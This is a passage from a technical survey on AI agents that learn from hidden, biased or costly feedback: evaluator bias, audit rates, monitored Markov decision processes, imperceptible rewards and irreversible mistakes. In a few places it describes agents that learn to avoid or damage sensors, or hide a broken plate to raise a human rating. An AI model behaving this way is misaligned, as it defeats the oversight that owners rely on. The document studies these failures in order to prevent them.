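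With decoupled feedback, any other pair of rewards would require both states to be corrupt. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can get reports about each state from either one state known to be safe or more than 2q different states. With q = 3, seven reports are enough, because at least four of them are correct. The average regret per step then tends to zero. The bound on learning time grows exponentially with the distance between states, so the result shows that learning is possible but doesn't provide a practical method.

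A careful human evaluation back in the laboratory can meet the first condition, and stories that describe many situations can meet the second. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the person's actions mostly give information about states that are easy to reach.

The theorem assumes that an error depends on where the agent receives a report, not on what the report is about. This is plausible for a broken sensor but much less so for human misjudgement, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that other assumptions would suit that case better. If every reviewer overlooks the same kind of security flaw, seven reports from seven places will all be wrong.

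### Honest about some things, biased about others

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, study errors that do depend on the subject. An evaluator might judge answers about mathematics honestly but agree with the user on politics. For an action a in context x, the score from evaluator m is

score = true reward(x, a) + bias_m(x, a) + noise

Their first theorem covers learners that combine the scores into one number, such as the mean or median, and learn to maximise it. If the bias in some contexts is large enough to make a wrong action look best, a learner that succeeds will choose that action there nearly every time. If such contexts make up 5% of rounds and the wrong action loses at least 0.5 each time, the regret over a million rounds is about 25,000 or more.

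This leaves open whether a cleverer learner could work out who is honest by studying the individual scores. A two-world argument shows that it can't. Suppose everyone is honest about ordinary questions. On critical questions, one of the actions A and B has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the evaluators behave as follows:

| Evaluators | Report on critical questions, in both worlds | World 1: A is better | World 2: B is better |
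|---|---|---|---|
| First group, 40% | "A is better" | Honest | Biased |
| Second group, 40% | "B is better" | Biased | Honest |
| Everyone else, 20% | "They are equal" | Uninformative | Uninformative |

The learner receives the same reports in both worlds, so it behaves identically in both. On critical questions, each choice of A adds 1 to its regret in world 2, and each choice of B adds 1 in world 1. If 5% of a million questions are critical, its regret is at least 25,000 in one of the worlds. The evaluators' records on ordinary questions don't help the learner, because both groups' records are perfect. It also doesn't help that 40% of the evaluators are honest about everything.

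The argument needs two opposed groups. If there were only one biased group and it gave the same ranking in both worlds, that ranking would be correct in one of them. All the evaluators would then agree in that world and disagree in the other, so the learner could tell the worlds apart.

### Learning when to trust each evaluator

Ghasemi and Crowley add occasional audits that reveal whether the chosen action was actually good. Their algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, works as follows in each round:

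1. For each evaluator, it predicts from the context how likely that evaluator is to be honest.
2. It chooses the action with the highest plausible reward and collects everyone's scores.
3. With a small probability p, it requests an audit, checks which scores agree with the result, and updates its predictions of who is honest in such contexts.
4. It updates its estimate of the reward, giving more weight to the evaluators it trusts.

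Trusting a biased evaluator is worse than ignoring an honest one, because it leaves a permanent error in the reward estimate and makes regret grow linearly, while losing an honest evaluator's data only slows learning.

For a fixed audit rate, Ghasemi and Crowley give a regret bound of order

√(d_VC · n) + d√n

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features that describe a context, and d_VC is the VC dimension of the rules that might separate an evaluator's honest contexts from the biased ones. An evaluator who is biased about one clearly defined topic is therefore easier to learn about than one whose bias follows a complicated pattern. The bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features and that the set of candidate rules includes the right one. Someone also has to be honest in every context. The algorithm rescales its weights so that they add up to 1, so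 where everyone is biased it still learns from somebody.

In the main simulation, contexts had 20 features and there were five actions and ten evaluators. Two evaluators were always honest. Three were honest in half of the possible contexts and inverted their scores in the other half. The remaining five approved of everything. If inverting means reporting 1 − r instead of r, then wherever all three do so the average score is

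0.2r + 0.3(1 − r) + 0.5 = 0.8 − 0.1r

so better actions get lower scores. The regret of CESA-LinUCB levelled off at about 100. A standard algorithm that used the average score had linear regret, and one that used the median did even worse, with a regret above 1,900.

The simulation supports the idea of weighting evaluators by audited honesty, but it is a weak test of whether the algorithm learns *when* to trust someone. The two evaluators who were honest everywhere received 60% to 80% of the total weight, while the three who were honest half the time received about as little as those who approved of everything. A simpler method that learned one fixed weight per evaluator might therefore have done nearly as well. Evaluators who approve of everything also become harder to detect as the learner improves, because their scores disagree with an audit only when the chosen action was bad.

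### How often to audit

In the simulations, auditing fewer than 1% of rounds led to high regret. Results improved as the audit rate rose to about 5%, and auditing more than that made almost no difference. These results do not include any penalty for auditing.

To include their price, suppose that each audit costs 1, on the same scale as the loss from a bad action. With audits in a share p of the rounds, the learner has pn correct labels from which to learn whom to trust. The earlier trade-off between remaining error and the price of tests then gives a total of about

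√(n/p) + pn

The two terms are equal at p = n^(−1/3), where each is n^(2/3). The exact minimum is at p = (4n)^(−1/3), which is about 0.63 times as large. With all other constants set to 1, this gives:

| Rounds (n) | Best audit rate | Number of audits | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.7% | 180 | 550 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.63% | 6,300 | 18,900 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.063% | 630,000 | 1,890,000 |

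Over a million rounds, a fixed audit rate of 5% would give a total of about 54,500, almost all of it from audits. An operator should therefore not reuse a percentage from a small trial in a large deployment.

The rate n^(2/3) is that of a hard game, and the classification theorem implies that no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case. In the two-world example, only audits can separate A from B, and they are dominated for the same reason as audits of outputs that have already been released. (With the fixed rewards in the table, a single audit of a critical question would settle the matter. The n^(2/3) rate applies when the better action varies from question to question and the learner has to detect a small average difference.)

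All this depends on the auditor being right where the evaluators are wrong. If the auditor shares the first group's bias, audits of critical questions give the same result in both worlds, and the game is hopeless again at any audit rate. The audits also have to include the critical questions. If these are 5% of the total and the learner audits at random, 19 out of 20 audits provide no information about who is honest on the critical questions.

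### A fixed budget when nobody knows where to look

Wu (2026), in *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback*, asks how many audits a learner needs if it doesn't know in advance which ones will be informative. (Gaussian processes are a standard way to predict the quality of one option from that of similar ones.)

Imagine a company choosing between prompts for a support chatbot. For each request it picks a prompt, sees at no cost which category the exchange belongs to, and decides whether to buy a reliable human verdict. It can buy at most M verdicts. In some categories the prompt affects whether the answer is good. In the others, every prompt succeeds half the time, so a verdict is accurate but useless for choosing a prompt. For prompt a, the probability of a good verdict is

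½ + u(a) in an informative category, and ½ in any other

The company has a finite list of possible sets of informative categories and a finite list of possible functions u, but doesn't know which set and which function are the true ones.

The number of audits the company needs is proportional to the product of two quantities, up to a logarithmic factor. The first, τ\*, measures how thinly the company has to spread its audits. It is the smallest total weight that can be distributed over the categories so that every possible set receives a weight of at least 1. If there are four possible sets and no two share a category, τ\* is 4, and each set gets a quarter of the audits. If one category belongs to all four sets, τ\* is 1, and the company can put all its audits in that category.

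The second quantity measures how hard it is to compare the actions in an informative category. In Wu's main example, each action sets one of d switches up or down. Only one switch matters, and its position raises or lowers the success probability by Δ. The second quantity is then d/Δ², so the audit scale is

τ\* · d/Δ²

With four separate sets, two switches and Δ = 0.25, the scale is 4 × 32 = 128. Wu's algorithm spreads its audits over the categories and actions in fixed proportions. Once it has used them all, it chooses the action that is best under the most likely explanation of the verdicts. About 4,400 audits guarantee that the total expected regret from a wrong final choice stays below 1 over a million rounds. Collecting these audits takes longer if the relevant categories are rare. If those categories make up a quarter of all requests, the algorithm needs about 17,700 rounds, and it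 still uses inferior actions during that time.

Wu also proves a lower bound that covers learners that choose each action and audit based on what they have seen. In the same example, any learner with six audits or fewer has regret of at least 31,250 over a million rounds if the informative categories make up a quarter of requests. The upper and lower bounds depend on τ\*, d and Δ in the same way, but six and 4,400 are far apart, so the theory is a better guide to how the required number of audits grows than to how many to budget for.

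The short list of possible sets is essential. Suppose instead that any 5% of a huge number of categories might be the informative ones, and that the same category hardly ever comes up twice. The learner then can't use one verdict to decide where to look for the next, so it has to pool all its verdicts. Pooling shrinks the visible effect from Δ to 0.05Δ, and detecting an effect 20 times smaller takes 400 times as many audits as a single known category would need. With a short list and the same τ\* of 20, the learner needs only 20 times as many.

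### What happened with fitted models

Wu's simulations with an exact model mostly favour selective auditing. They compared two versions of Thompson sampling in 36 settings with 8,192 rounds each. One version tracked both the informative categories and the best action, while the other ignored the categories. The first had 44% less regret with 128 audits and 66% less with 512, and it was not clearly worse in any setting.

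However, this Thompson sampling method has no proven guarantee. The algorithm that has one performed worse, with an average regret of 196 compared with 84. A third algorithm follows the guaranteed design for a quarter of its audit plan and adapts the rest. It reduced regret by about 7% relative to a fixed design, but its theoretical limit on the probability of a wrong final choice was 100% in all 24 settings, so the limit guaranteed nothing. In a follow-up comparison, it took almost five times as many rounds to collect its audits as methods that audited every round until their budget ran out.

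The advantage disappeared when the model was wrong. When the true quality of the actions differed from every function on the list by up to 0.05, the Thompson sampling method had 40% more regret than its simpler counterpart. With a difference of up to 0.10, it had 80% more.

In real tasks, the company must estimate the two lists from data. Wu tried this on JudgeBench, a benchmark for language models that judge other models' answers, using 144 trusted labels to fit the lists. The algorithm with the guarantee had 12 to 16 times the regret of a method that ignored category when auditing. Choosing the option that looked best on the 144 labels gave no regret.

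In a second study, the learner chose among 32 AI judges, with the majority opinion of 100 people as the trusted verdict. The fitted model could not represent how accurate the judges were, because nearly all its estimates hit the largest value it allowed. Selective auditing delayed the audits but did not change the regret. After diagnosing the problem, Wu changed the design. One new version had 42% less regret than auditing without regard to category, and another had 14% more. Wu treats these results as development evidence rather than confirmation, because the changes came after the first failure.

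The 591 labels in that study were too few to establish which judge was best. Wu conservatively calculated how many observations would be enough to certify the winner in each of four fitted comparisons. For two of them, the number was between 200,000 and about 300,000 for each estimated quantity, and for a third it was 391 million. The fourth was an exact tie, which no number of observations could settle.

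## Rewards hidden in tasks with many steps

In most of the games so far, what the learner does in one round has no effect on the next. In a longer task, an action can also change what the agent can observe later. A household robot can wash the dishes in a room with a camera, or save a job it is unsure about until the owner is home, but it can also learn to avoid the camera.

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. In each step the agent sees the current state and chooses an action. The state and action determine its reward and the probability of each possible next state. A reward is the negative of a loss, so higher is better. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. If γ is slightly below 1, the agent in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead.

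### Paying to see the reward

In the simplest version with hidden rewards, the agent can see the reward of its current step at a fixed cost c. Krueger, Evans and colleagues first presented this version at a workshop in 2016 and described it in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) stresses that rewards the agent doesn't see still count, so it can't avoid a low reward by not looking.

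With only one state, this problem is a partial monitoring game. A bandit with K arms has 2K actions, since the agent can play each arm with or without paying to see the reward. Krueger and colleagues place the game in the hard class, with regret of order n^(2/3), for the same reason that bought comparisons belong there.

They also note that the best strategy is to pay for a while and then stop for good. Without new information the agent's beliefs stay the same while the remaining horizon shrinks, so if paying isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. As with labels, an agent that values each observation separately stops too early. Their heuristic instead estimates how many observations in a row, m, it would take to change the agent's mind, and pays as long as

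c · m < α · (expected regret from committing now)

where α is a setting. If a look costs 2, a change of mind would take 50 looks and committing now has an expected regret of 300, an agent with α = 1 keeps paying, because 100 is less than 300. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and prices of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the other methods, but it coped better with changes in the price.

Having several states adds two considerations. First, the agent can see where its actions lead without paying, so it can explore the task for free and then decide which rewards are worth a look. Second, some rewards are never worth a look. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a reward for being there adds the same amount to every policy and cancels out when the agent compares them. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a long corridor that forks only at the end, where the agent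 should pay to see only the last two states. One of their rules sets the number of looks at each state and action to

k · (episodes left) · (value of knowing the reward, per episode) / c

where k is again a setting. With k = 1, 4,096 episodes left and a price of 10, a reward whose value would improve each episode by 0.1 gets 41 looks, and a reward in the corridor gets none.

### A monitor with its own states

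A fixed penalty for requesting feedback is a poor model of an owner who may be out or a sensor that may be broken. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the source of feedback as a second process, called the monitor, which runs alongside the environment.

| | Environment | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| State | Where the robot is, which dishes are dirty | Whether the owner is home, whether a sensor is on |
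| Action | Move, wash, wipe | Ask for feedback, switch on a sensor |
| Reward | Quality of the housework | Price of the monitoring |
| Does the agent see this reward? | Only if the monitor shows it | Always |

In each step the agent sees both states and chooses an action of each kind. The monitor's next state can depend on both, so walking into another room may put the robot out of a sensor's range. In place of the environment reward, the agent sees either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means the reward is unobservable. The agent's goal is to maximise the sum of both kinds of reward, including rewards it never sees.

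The symbol ⊥ means that the reward is unobserved, not that it is zero. Water on the floor is just as bad if the owner is out when the robot spills it. A robot that records a missing reward as zero could conclude that it can escape penalties by avoiding or damaging the sensors. Parisi and colleagues considered treating the penalty as delayed until the owner comes home and finds the wet floor, but the reward would then depend on earlier events, and the state would have to include a long record of them.

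Whether the agent can learn to do well depends on which reward functions it can tell apart. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they would produce the same feedback whatever the agent did. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, define three kinds of process this way:

| Process | Definition |
|---|---|
| Solvable | Some policy is optimal under all the indistinguishable reward functions |
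| Unsolvable | No policy is optimal under all of them |
| Hopeless (an extreme case of unsolvable) | Every policy is optimal under at least one of them |

"Hopeless" has a stronger meaning here than in partial monitoring. In an unsolvable process, any policy is suboptimal under at least one reward function that the agent can never rule out, so its worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, which is enough to make a game hopeless in partial monitoring. "Solvable" corresponds roughly to global observability. A solvable process can be easy or hard, because the term does not indicate how quickly the agent can learn.

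### The button and the coins

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example of a solvable process in which an optimistic agent never learns. The agent starts near the left end of a corridor, with a small coin one step to the left and a large coin several steps to the right. It gets the reward for any coin it collects, but it sees that reward only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button carries a penalty.

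Suppose the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, the large one is four steps away, pushing the button takes one step and reduces the reward by 0.2, and γ is 0.9. An optimistic agent initially assumes each coin is worth 1.

| Plan | Value the agent expects | True value | Does the agent see the coin's value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left coin | 1 | 0.1 | No |
| Push the button, then take the left coin | 0.7 | −0.11 | Yes |
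| Take the right coin | 0.73 | 0.73 | No |
| Push the button, then take the right coin | 0.46 | 0.46 | Yes |

The agent takes the left coin, sees ⊥ and has no reason to change its estimate, so it does the same in every later attempt and loses 0.63 each time. Checking each coin once would have added only about 1.1 to its regret in total. The agent is stuck for the same reason as the optimistic shop.

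More feedback elsewhere would not help. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling describe a version in which every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with the distance from the large coin. The agent sees a reward at almost every step, but it still takes the small coin because that ends the penalties sooner.

Their remedy is to choose where to explore without using any estimate of reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. In each step t, it does the following:

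1. It finds the state and action with the lowest count, N.
2. If (log t)/N is above a threshold, it heads for that state and tries that action.
3. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The agent trains a separate function for reaching each pair of state and action, with a reward of 1 for reaching the pair and 0 otherwise. The agent can always see this artificial reward, so hidden rewards don't interfere with exploration. In the corridor, it eventually pushes the button because it has rarely done so.

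Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other, the monitor must be able to show each reward in some situation, and the monitor must never show a false number. The first condition rules out tasks where a mistake can't be undone. Exploration also takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time. With 100 pairs, an average of at most ten steps to reach any of them, and a threshold of 1, their bound on this share is about 1.5% after a million steps.

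By then the agent is guaranteed to have tried each pair only about 14 times, because log t grows so slowly. Fourteen tries are enough if one look reveals a coin's exact value, as in the experiments below, but far too few for the worst case of a hard game with noisy rewards. Under the earlier estimate of m + n/√m, 14 tests in a million rounds give a regret of about 267,000, while the best number of tests gives 18,900. A guarantee that the agent eventually behaves optimally is therefore much weaker than a good regret bound.

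The experiments used small grid worlds in which nearer coins worth 0.1 distract the agent from one worth 1. Some grids also had quicksand, toxic clouds or a current that pushes the agent back. Parisi and colleagues combined each grid with full visibility and with five monitors:

| Monitor | How the agent gets to see a reward |
|---|---|
| Random | The monitor hides each non-zero reward half of the time |
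| Ask | The agent pays 0.2 per request |
| Button | A button switches monitoring on, at 0.2 per step while it is on |
| Many experts | The agent pays 0.2 to ask an expert, but only one, chosen at random, is available |
| Level up | The agent takes a correct sequence of actions at 0.2 each, and a wrong one sends it back to the start |

They compared the method with five other ways of exploring: optimistic starting values, plain random exploration and three kinds of bonus for trying something rare. All the agents filled in missing rewards with predictions from a reward model trained on the visible ones. Across 100 runs per setting, only the new method found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every grid and monitor.

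Optimism was the best method when every reward was visible and actions had predictable results, but hiding half of the rewards at random made it fail. The alternatives need an accurate reward model to explore well, which they can get only by exploring well.

### When some rewards are never visible

The convergence proof does not apply if the monitor can never show some of the rewards, for example because nobody supervises the robot at night. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume that such rewards have their lowest possible value. They call the best policy under this assumption minimax-optimal. In their example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it can never see, which may be a snake or a treasure chest. It should choose the gold.

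Assuming the worst too early would discourage the agent from looking for rewards that it could have seen. Their algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In an "optimise" episode it pursues the task. It adds a bonus to uncertain estimates, to encourage exploration, but gives the lowest possible value to any reward it has never seen. In an "observe" episode it ignores the task and tries to see those rewards. If an action has failed to reveal its reward N times, the incentive to try it again is an upper estimate of the chance that it will work next time:

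1 − exp(−b/N)

With b = 3, this is 26% after ten failures, 3% after a hundred and 0.3% after a thousand, so the agent gradually gives up. In the practical version, the number of "observe" episodes grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound for monitored processes that holds after a finite number of steps. With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal one in all but about

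|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁵ · ρ)

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If a supervisor answers only one request in twenty, the bound is therefore twenty times as large as with one who always answers. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler bandit problem that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable.

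The rest of the bound is less informative, since the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is ten billion when γ = 0.99. The bound is also weaker than the best rate for hard games. If the agent loses up to 1 in each exceptional step and up to ε in each of the others, its total loss is about 1/ε³ + εn. The best choice of ε makes this of order n^(3/4), the rate Piccolboni and Schindelhauer first proved for finite games. The algorithm may do better, but the bound doesn't establish it.

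One test task was a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several cells whose reward of −10 was never visible. The agent could see the other rewards by switching on a monitor, which reduced its total reward by 0.2 per step. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid both the snake and the hidden cells, even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. The method from *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* kept entering the hidden cells because it never corrected its random initial estimates of their rewards. When the researchers gave Monitored MBIE-EB a model of the unreliable monitor in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps. In a wider comparison on 48 combinations of task and monitor, it beat the older method in 43 and performed about equally in the other five.

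These results are good evidence for the exploration strategy but weaker evidence for pessimism, because the hidden cells were as bad as the algorithm assumed. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the older method would also converge in such tasks if it started from pessimistic guesses. They tuned their algorithm's settings by hand for each environment.

Pessimism can be a poor choice for keeping regret low. Suppose the gold is worth 0.1 and the unseen option on the left is worth either 0 or 1. The pessimistic agent always takes the gold, so it loses 0.9 every time if the other option is worth 1. An agent that goes left 90% of the time loses an average of 0.09 in either case. Its regret still grows linearly, as it must in a hopeless game, but its worst-case regret is only a tenth as large. If the unseen option might be worth −10, the agent minimizes its worst-case regret by going left only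 about 8% of the time, which is close to full pessimism. For a system under human oversight, assuming the worst about everything people can't check is therefore sensible if a mistake could be very harmful, but otherwise it may lead to many needless refusals.

### Guessing rewards from similar situations

The methods so far keep a separate count for every state, which is impossible in a large task. Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead trained neural networks to predict rewards, so that the agent can apply feedback from one state to similar ones. In their task, which has more than 10^18 states, the agent waters eight plants in a room of 10 × 10 cells, and the plants slowly dry out again. It gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

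In the first experiment, the agent could ask to see its reward, which reduced the reward by 0.2 for each step it asked. An agent with a reward model soon learned to water correctly and stopped asking. An agent that counted every hidden reward as 0 kept asking all the time, because watering a plant seemed to be worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 when observed and nothing otherwise. A third agent learned only from the steps whose reward it saw, and it asked whenever it watered a plant. All three used the same type of network, so how an agent treats missing feedback can determine whether it permanently depends on supervision.

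In the second experiment, feedback was available only in the left half of the room. The process is formally unsolvable, because the feedback is compatible with a world in which plants on the right should stay dry. But the agent also watered the plants on the right and earned nearly the same reward in both halves. The network in effect generalized as if plants of the same kind have the same needs everywhere, which rules out most of the indistinguishable reward functions.

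This assumption can be wrong. The researchers next put four cacti in the unsupervised half and set a penalty of 1 for watering a cactus. The cacti had their own code in the agent's input, but the agent watered them about as often as the other plants.

Their remedy is a cautious agent that doesn't rely on a single reward model. They trained 500 models on the same feedback from different random starts. The models tend to assign similar rewards for familiar plants but different rewards for new ones. The training method repeatedly draws N of the models and improves the policy's average performance under the k that give it the lowest scores. In this experiment, the supervised half contained ordinary plants and cacti, and the other half also had four plants of unfamiliar types. The table shows how many times per episode the agent watered each kind of plant. The figures for the cautious policies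 are the first column multiplied by the ratios in the paper.

| Plant | One reward model | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, supervised half | 3.28 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary, unsupervised half | 4.13 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| New type with code 1, 0, 0 | 4.01 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| New type with code 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Caution reduced the watering of new plants without reducing the care of familiar ones, though the cautious agent would also neglect a new plant that needed water. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the 4.01 arose because the network treated the exact opposite of the cactus code (0, 1, 1) as a "super-plant". This behaviour varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 8.0. Even without the cautious training, the agent almost never watered one of the other new types and never watered two more. The experiment therefore shows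 that caution can suppress one bad extrapolation, but not that disagreement between models reliably reveals what an agent doesn't know.

### Rewards defined by what an experiment could reveal

In monitored processes, the monitor either shows the agent a numerical reward or hides it. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* starts from rewards that the agent never sees. For example, a donor may care whether her gift saves a life in another country, although she will probably never find out.

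Kosoy shows that letting the reward depend on a hidden state of the world, which is an obvious approach, can make learning impossible. In the example, the agent has two actions. One always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The agent knows what each state is worth but not which action leads to which state, and every observation is the same blank. No mistake is permanent, since the agent can choose again in every step. But it never learns anything, so in one of the two possible worlds it loses at least 1/2 per step on average. In partial monitoring terms, this is a hopeless game with two actions and two outcomes.

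Replacing each hidden reward with its expected value given what the agent has seen doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the regret disappear. The replacement doesn't change the expected total of any policy, so an agent that maximises expected reward behaves as before. In the example, if γ is 0.99 and both worlds are equally likely, the agent expects a total of about 50 whatever it does, while an agent that knew the world would expect 99.5. After the replacement, every reward is 1/2 and both totals are 50. A regret bound for the replaced reward would therefore not show how much the agent loses by not knowing which world it is in.

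Kosoy's solution lets rewards depend only on differences that the agent could detect. An "instrumental state" specifies the probability of every sequence of observations under every policy. Two situations that no policy could tell apart are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. The counterexample violates this requirement because its two states have different rewards but lead to identical observations.

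An instrumental reward function assigns a number to every instrumental state. It must be continuous and respect mixtures. If a state is equivalent to tossing a fair coin to decide between two others, its reward must be halfway between theirs. Otherwise the reward would depend on whether the world contains a real coin toss or only something that looks exactly like one, which no one could determine by observation.

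Kosoy proves that every such reward has an experiment that measures it. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, there is an experiment that always ends and returns a number between −2 and 2 whose average is exactly the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, any experiment that always ends and returns a number within fixed limits defines an instrumental reward. A single result can be far off, like the importance-weighted estimates in a finite game, but the errors average to zero. The numbers the experiment assigns to its results play the same role as the function v in the definition of global observability.

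The experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips to exist inside a closed box. It uses levers on the outside to shape scrap metal, and hears only faint sounds from within. Opening a shutter lets it see the metal, but also makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the shape. The agent therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and look only often enough to learn which lever movements work. The factory that can test an item only by destroying it faces the same dilemma.

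Rewards can also be hidden when the agent sees the whole state. In another example, a robot has to sort balls by weight. It can see that some are gold and others silver, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier. To find out, it has to experiment with a ball.

### The rate for imperceptible rewards

Kosoy's regret bound covers the second kind of problem, in which the agent sees the state but has to learn what it means. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the average regret per step is at most a constant times

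∛( (τ + t) · (D₁ + 1) · (D₂ + 1) · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ)) )

Here t is the longest expected duration of an experiment, and τ is the largest difference in total future value between two starting states. D₁ and D₂ are two measures of how varied the possible reward functions are. Kosoy obtains τ by dividing a difference in values by 1 − γ. The result is finite only if the values are averages per step, so the regret must be a per-step average too.

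To compare this with a finite game, one can treat 1/(1 − γ) as the horizon n and multiply the average by n. The total regret is then at most of order

n · (ln n / n)^(1/3) = n^(2/3) · (ln n)^(1/3)

This is the rate for hard games, apart from the logarithm. With a horizon of a million steps and all constants set to 1, it comes to about 24,000, compared with 10,000 for n^(2/3) alone.

The algorithm behind the bound makes the agreement less surprising. It alternates between ordinary episodes, in which it picks a plausible model of the world at random and acts on it, and interludes, in which it carries out the experiment. If it runs m experiments of t steps each, the earlier trade-off becomes

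t · m + n/√m

The minimum regret is proportional to t^(1/3) · n^(2/3), which has the same powers of t and n as Kosoy's bound if t is much larger than τ. An experiment that takes eight times as long therefore doubles the regret. For a million steps and an experiment of ten steps, it is best to run about 1,360 experiments, or one every 740 steps. Without the interludes, the algorithm would be a form of Thompson sampling, which might never run the experiment.

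The match has three limits. First, the proof produces a second term, which grows only like √n up to logarithmic factors and has the same form as the bound for visible rewards. Kosoy warns that this term may matter in practice because it depends on how complicated the world's dynamics are, and a realistic model can have exponentially many states.

Second, Kosoy averages the regret over a prior, whereas the rate for hard games is for the worst case, which can be much larger. Suppose the gap between two actions is equally likely to have any size between 0 and 1. After m tests, the agent is likely to choose wrongly only if the gap is below about 1/√m. The gap is that small with a probability of about 1/√m, and a wrong choice then loses at most about 1/√m per step. The total regret over n steps is therefore about m + n/m. For a million steps, this is 2,000 with m = 1,000, compared with 18,900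 in the worst case. A prior that makes near-ties more common brings the rate back towards n^(2/3).

Third, the bound has no condition analogous to local observability. The algorithm interrupts its work to experiment even when ordinary actions would have revealed the same information, so its guarantee for an easy task is no better than for a hard one.

The theorem also assumes that no mistake is permanent, so it doesn't cover tasks where the agent can destroy itself or something irreplaceable. For those tasks, Kosoy suggests letting an advisor take over risky decisions.

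### Two ideas of a learnable reward

Kosoy describes the problem of paying a fixed price to see the reward as a special case of imperceptible rewards, and it is also the simplest kind of monitored process. But the two general theories differ in what they count as learnable:

| Problem | Monitored process | Instrumental reward |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a fixed price to see the reward | Solvable | Learnable |
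| Sorting balls by weight, if nobody ever scores the sorting | Unsolvable | Learnable |
| An unavoidable state whose reward nobody can ever see | Solvable on one definition | Reward not instrumental |
| Two actions with different rewards and only blank feedback | Unsolvable | Reward not instrumental |

In the second row, the reward in a monitored process can be any number for each state and action, so weighing a ball gives no information about it. Kosoy's robot has prior knowledge that the reward depends on weight, so it can learn about the reward from the scales. The network that watered plants in the unsupervised half of the room relied on a similar link, but it had inferred the link from examples, and the link did not hold for the cacti.

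The third row depends on which paper's definition one uses. Mohammedalamen and Bowling require only that some policy is best under every indistinguishable reward function, and the reward of an unavoidable state can't change which policy that is. Kazemipour and colleagues call a process unsolvable if even one reward can never become visible. Their definition is stricter than acting well requires, just as zero ambiguity about an evaluator's values is stricter than global observability. Kosoy's condition is also sufficient but not necessary. In the game with comparisons, the reward is not instrumental, because a tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones, but the game is still easy.

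In both theories, the designer must ensure that the feedback is honest. The convergence proof for monitored processes requires a monitor that shows either the true reward or nothing, which excludes mistaken evaluators. Kosoy's theory has no such condition, because the experiment itself defines the reward. If the experiment is to ask a person for a rating, the reward of a situation is the average rating the person would give in it. A robot would raise this reward by hiding the broken plate before the owner looks, even if it made no error in learning.

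## Asking a mentor when a mistake cannot be undone

The convergence proof for monitored processes and Kosoy's bound for imperceptible rewards both assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. Without that assumption, an agent can fail even if it sees every reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that gets a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters what Kosoy calls a trap, a state in which it gets 0 forever, whatever it does. In a second possible world, b is the safe action and a leads to the trap, and the agent doesn't know which world it is in.

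The agent could learn which of the two worlds it is in from a single try, and if it could then start again, its regret would be at most about 1. Because it can't start again, it loses on average about half of the total reward in at least one of the two worlds, or 500,000 over a million steps. This problem doesn't arise in an ordinary partial monitoring game, where outcomes don't depend on what the learner does.

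Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or by resetting the agent after each episode. Some instead measure regret only from the state the agent has reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that, by this measure, an agent in a trap counts as successful because no other action there would be better.

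Exploration is dangerous for the same reason. In a hard game, a learner makes about 10,000 informative plays in a million rounds. If each play had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing irreparable harm, the chance of avoiding such harm in all of them would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

### The chance of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum of losses with a product. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. In each round t the learner sees an input and chooses an action. Its payoff μₜ is the chance that no catastrophe happens in that round, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is then

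μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μₙ

For a million rounds with the same risk in each, this gives:

| Risk per round | Sum of the risks | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | practically 0 |
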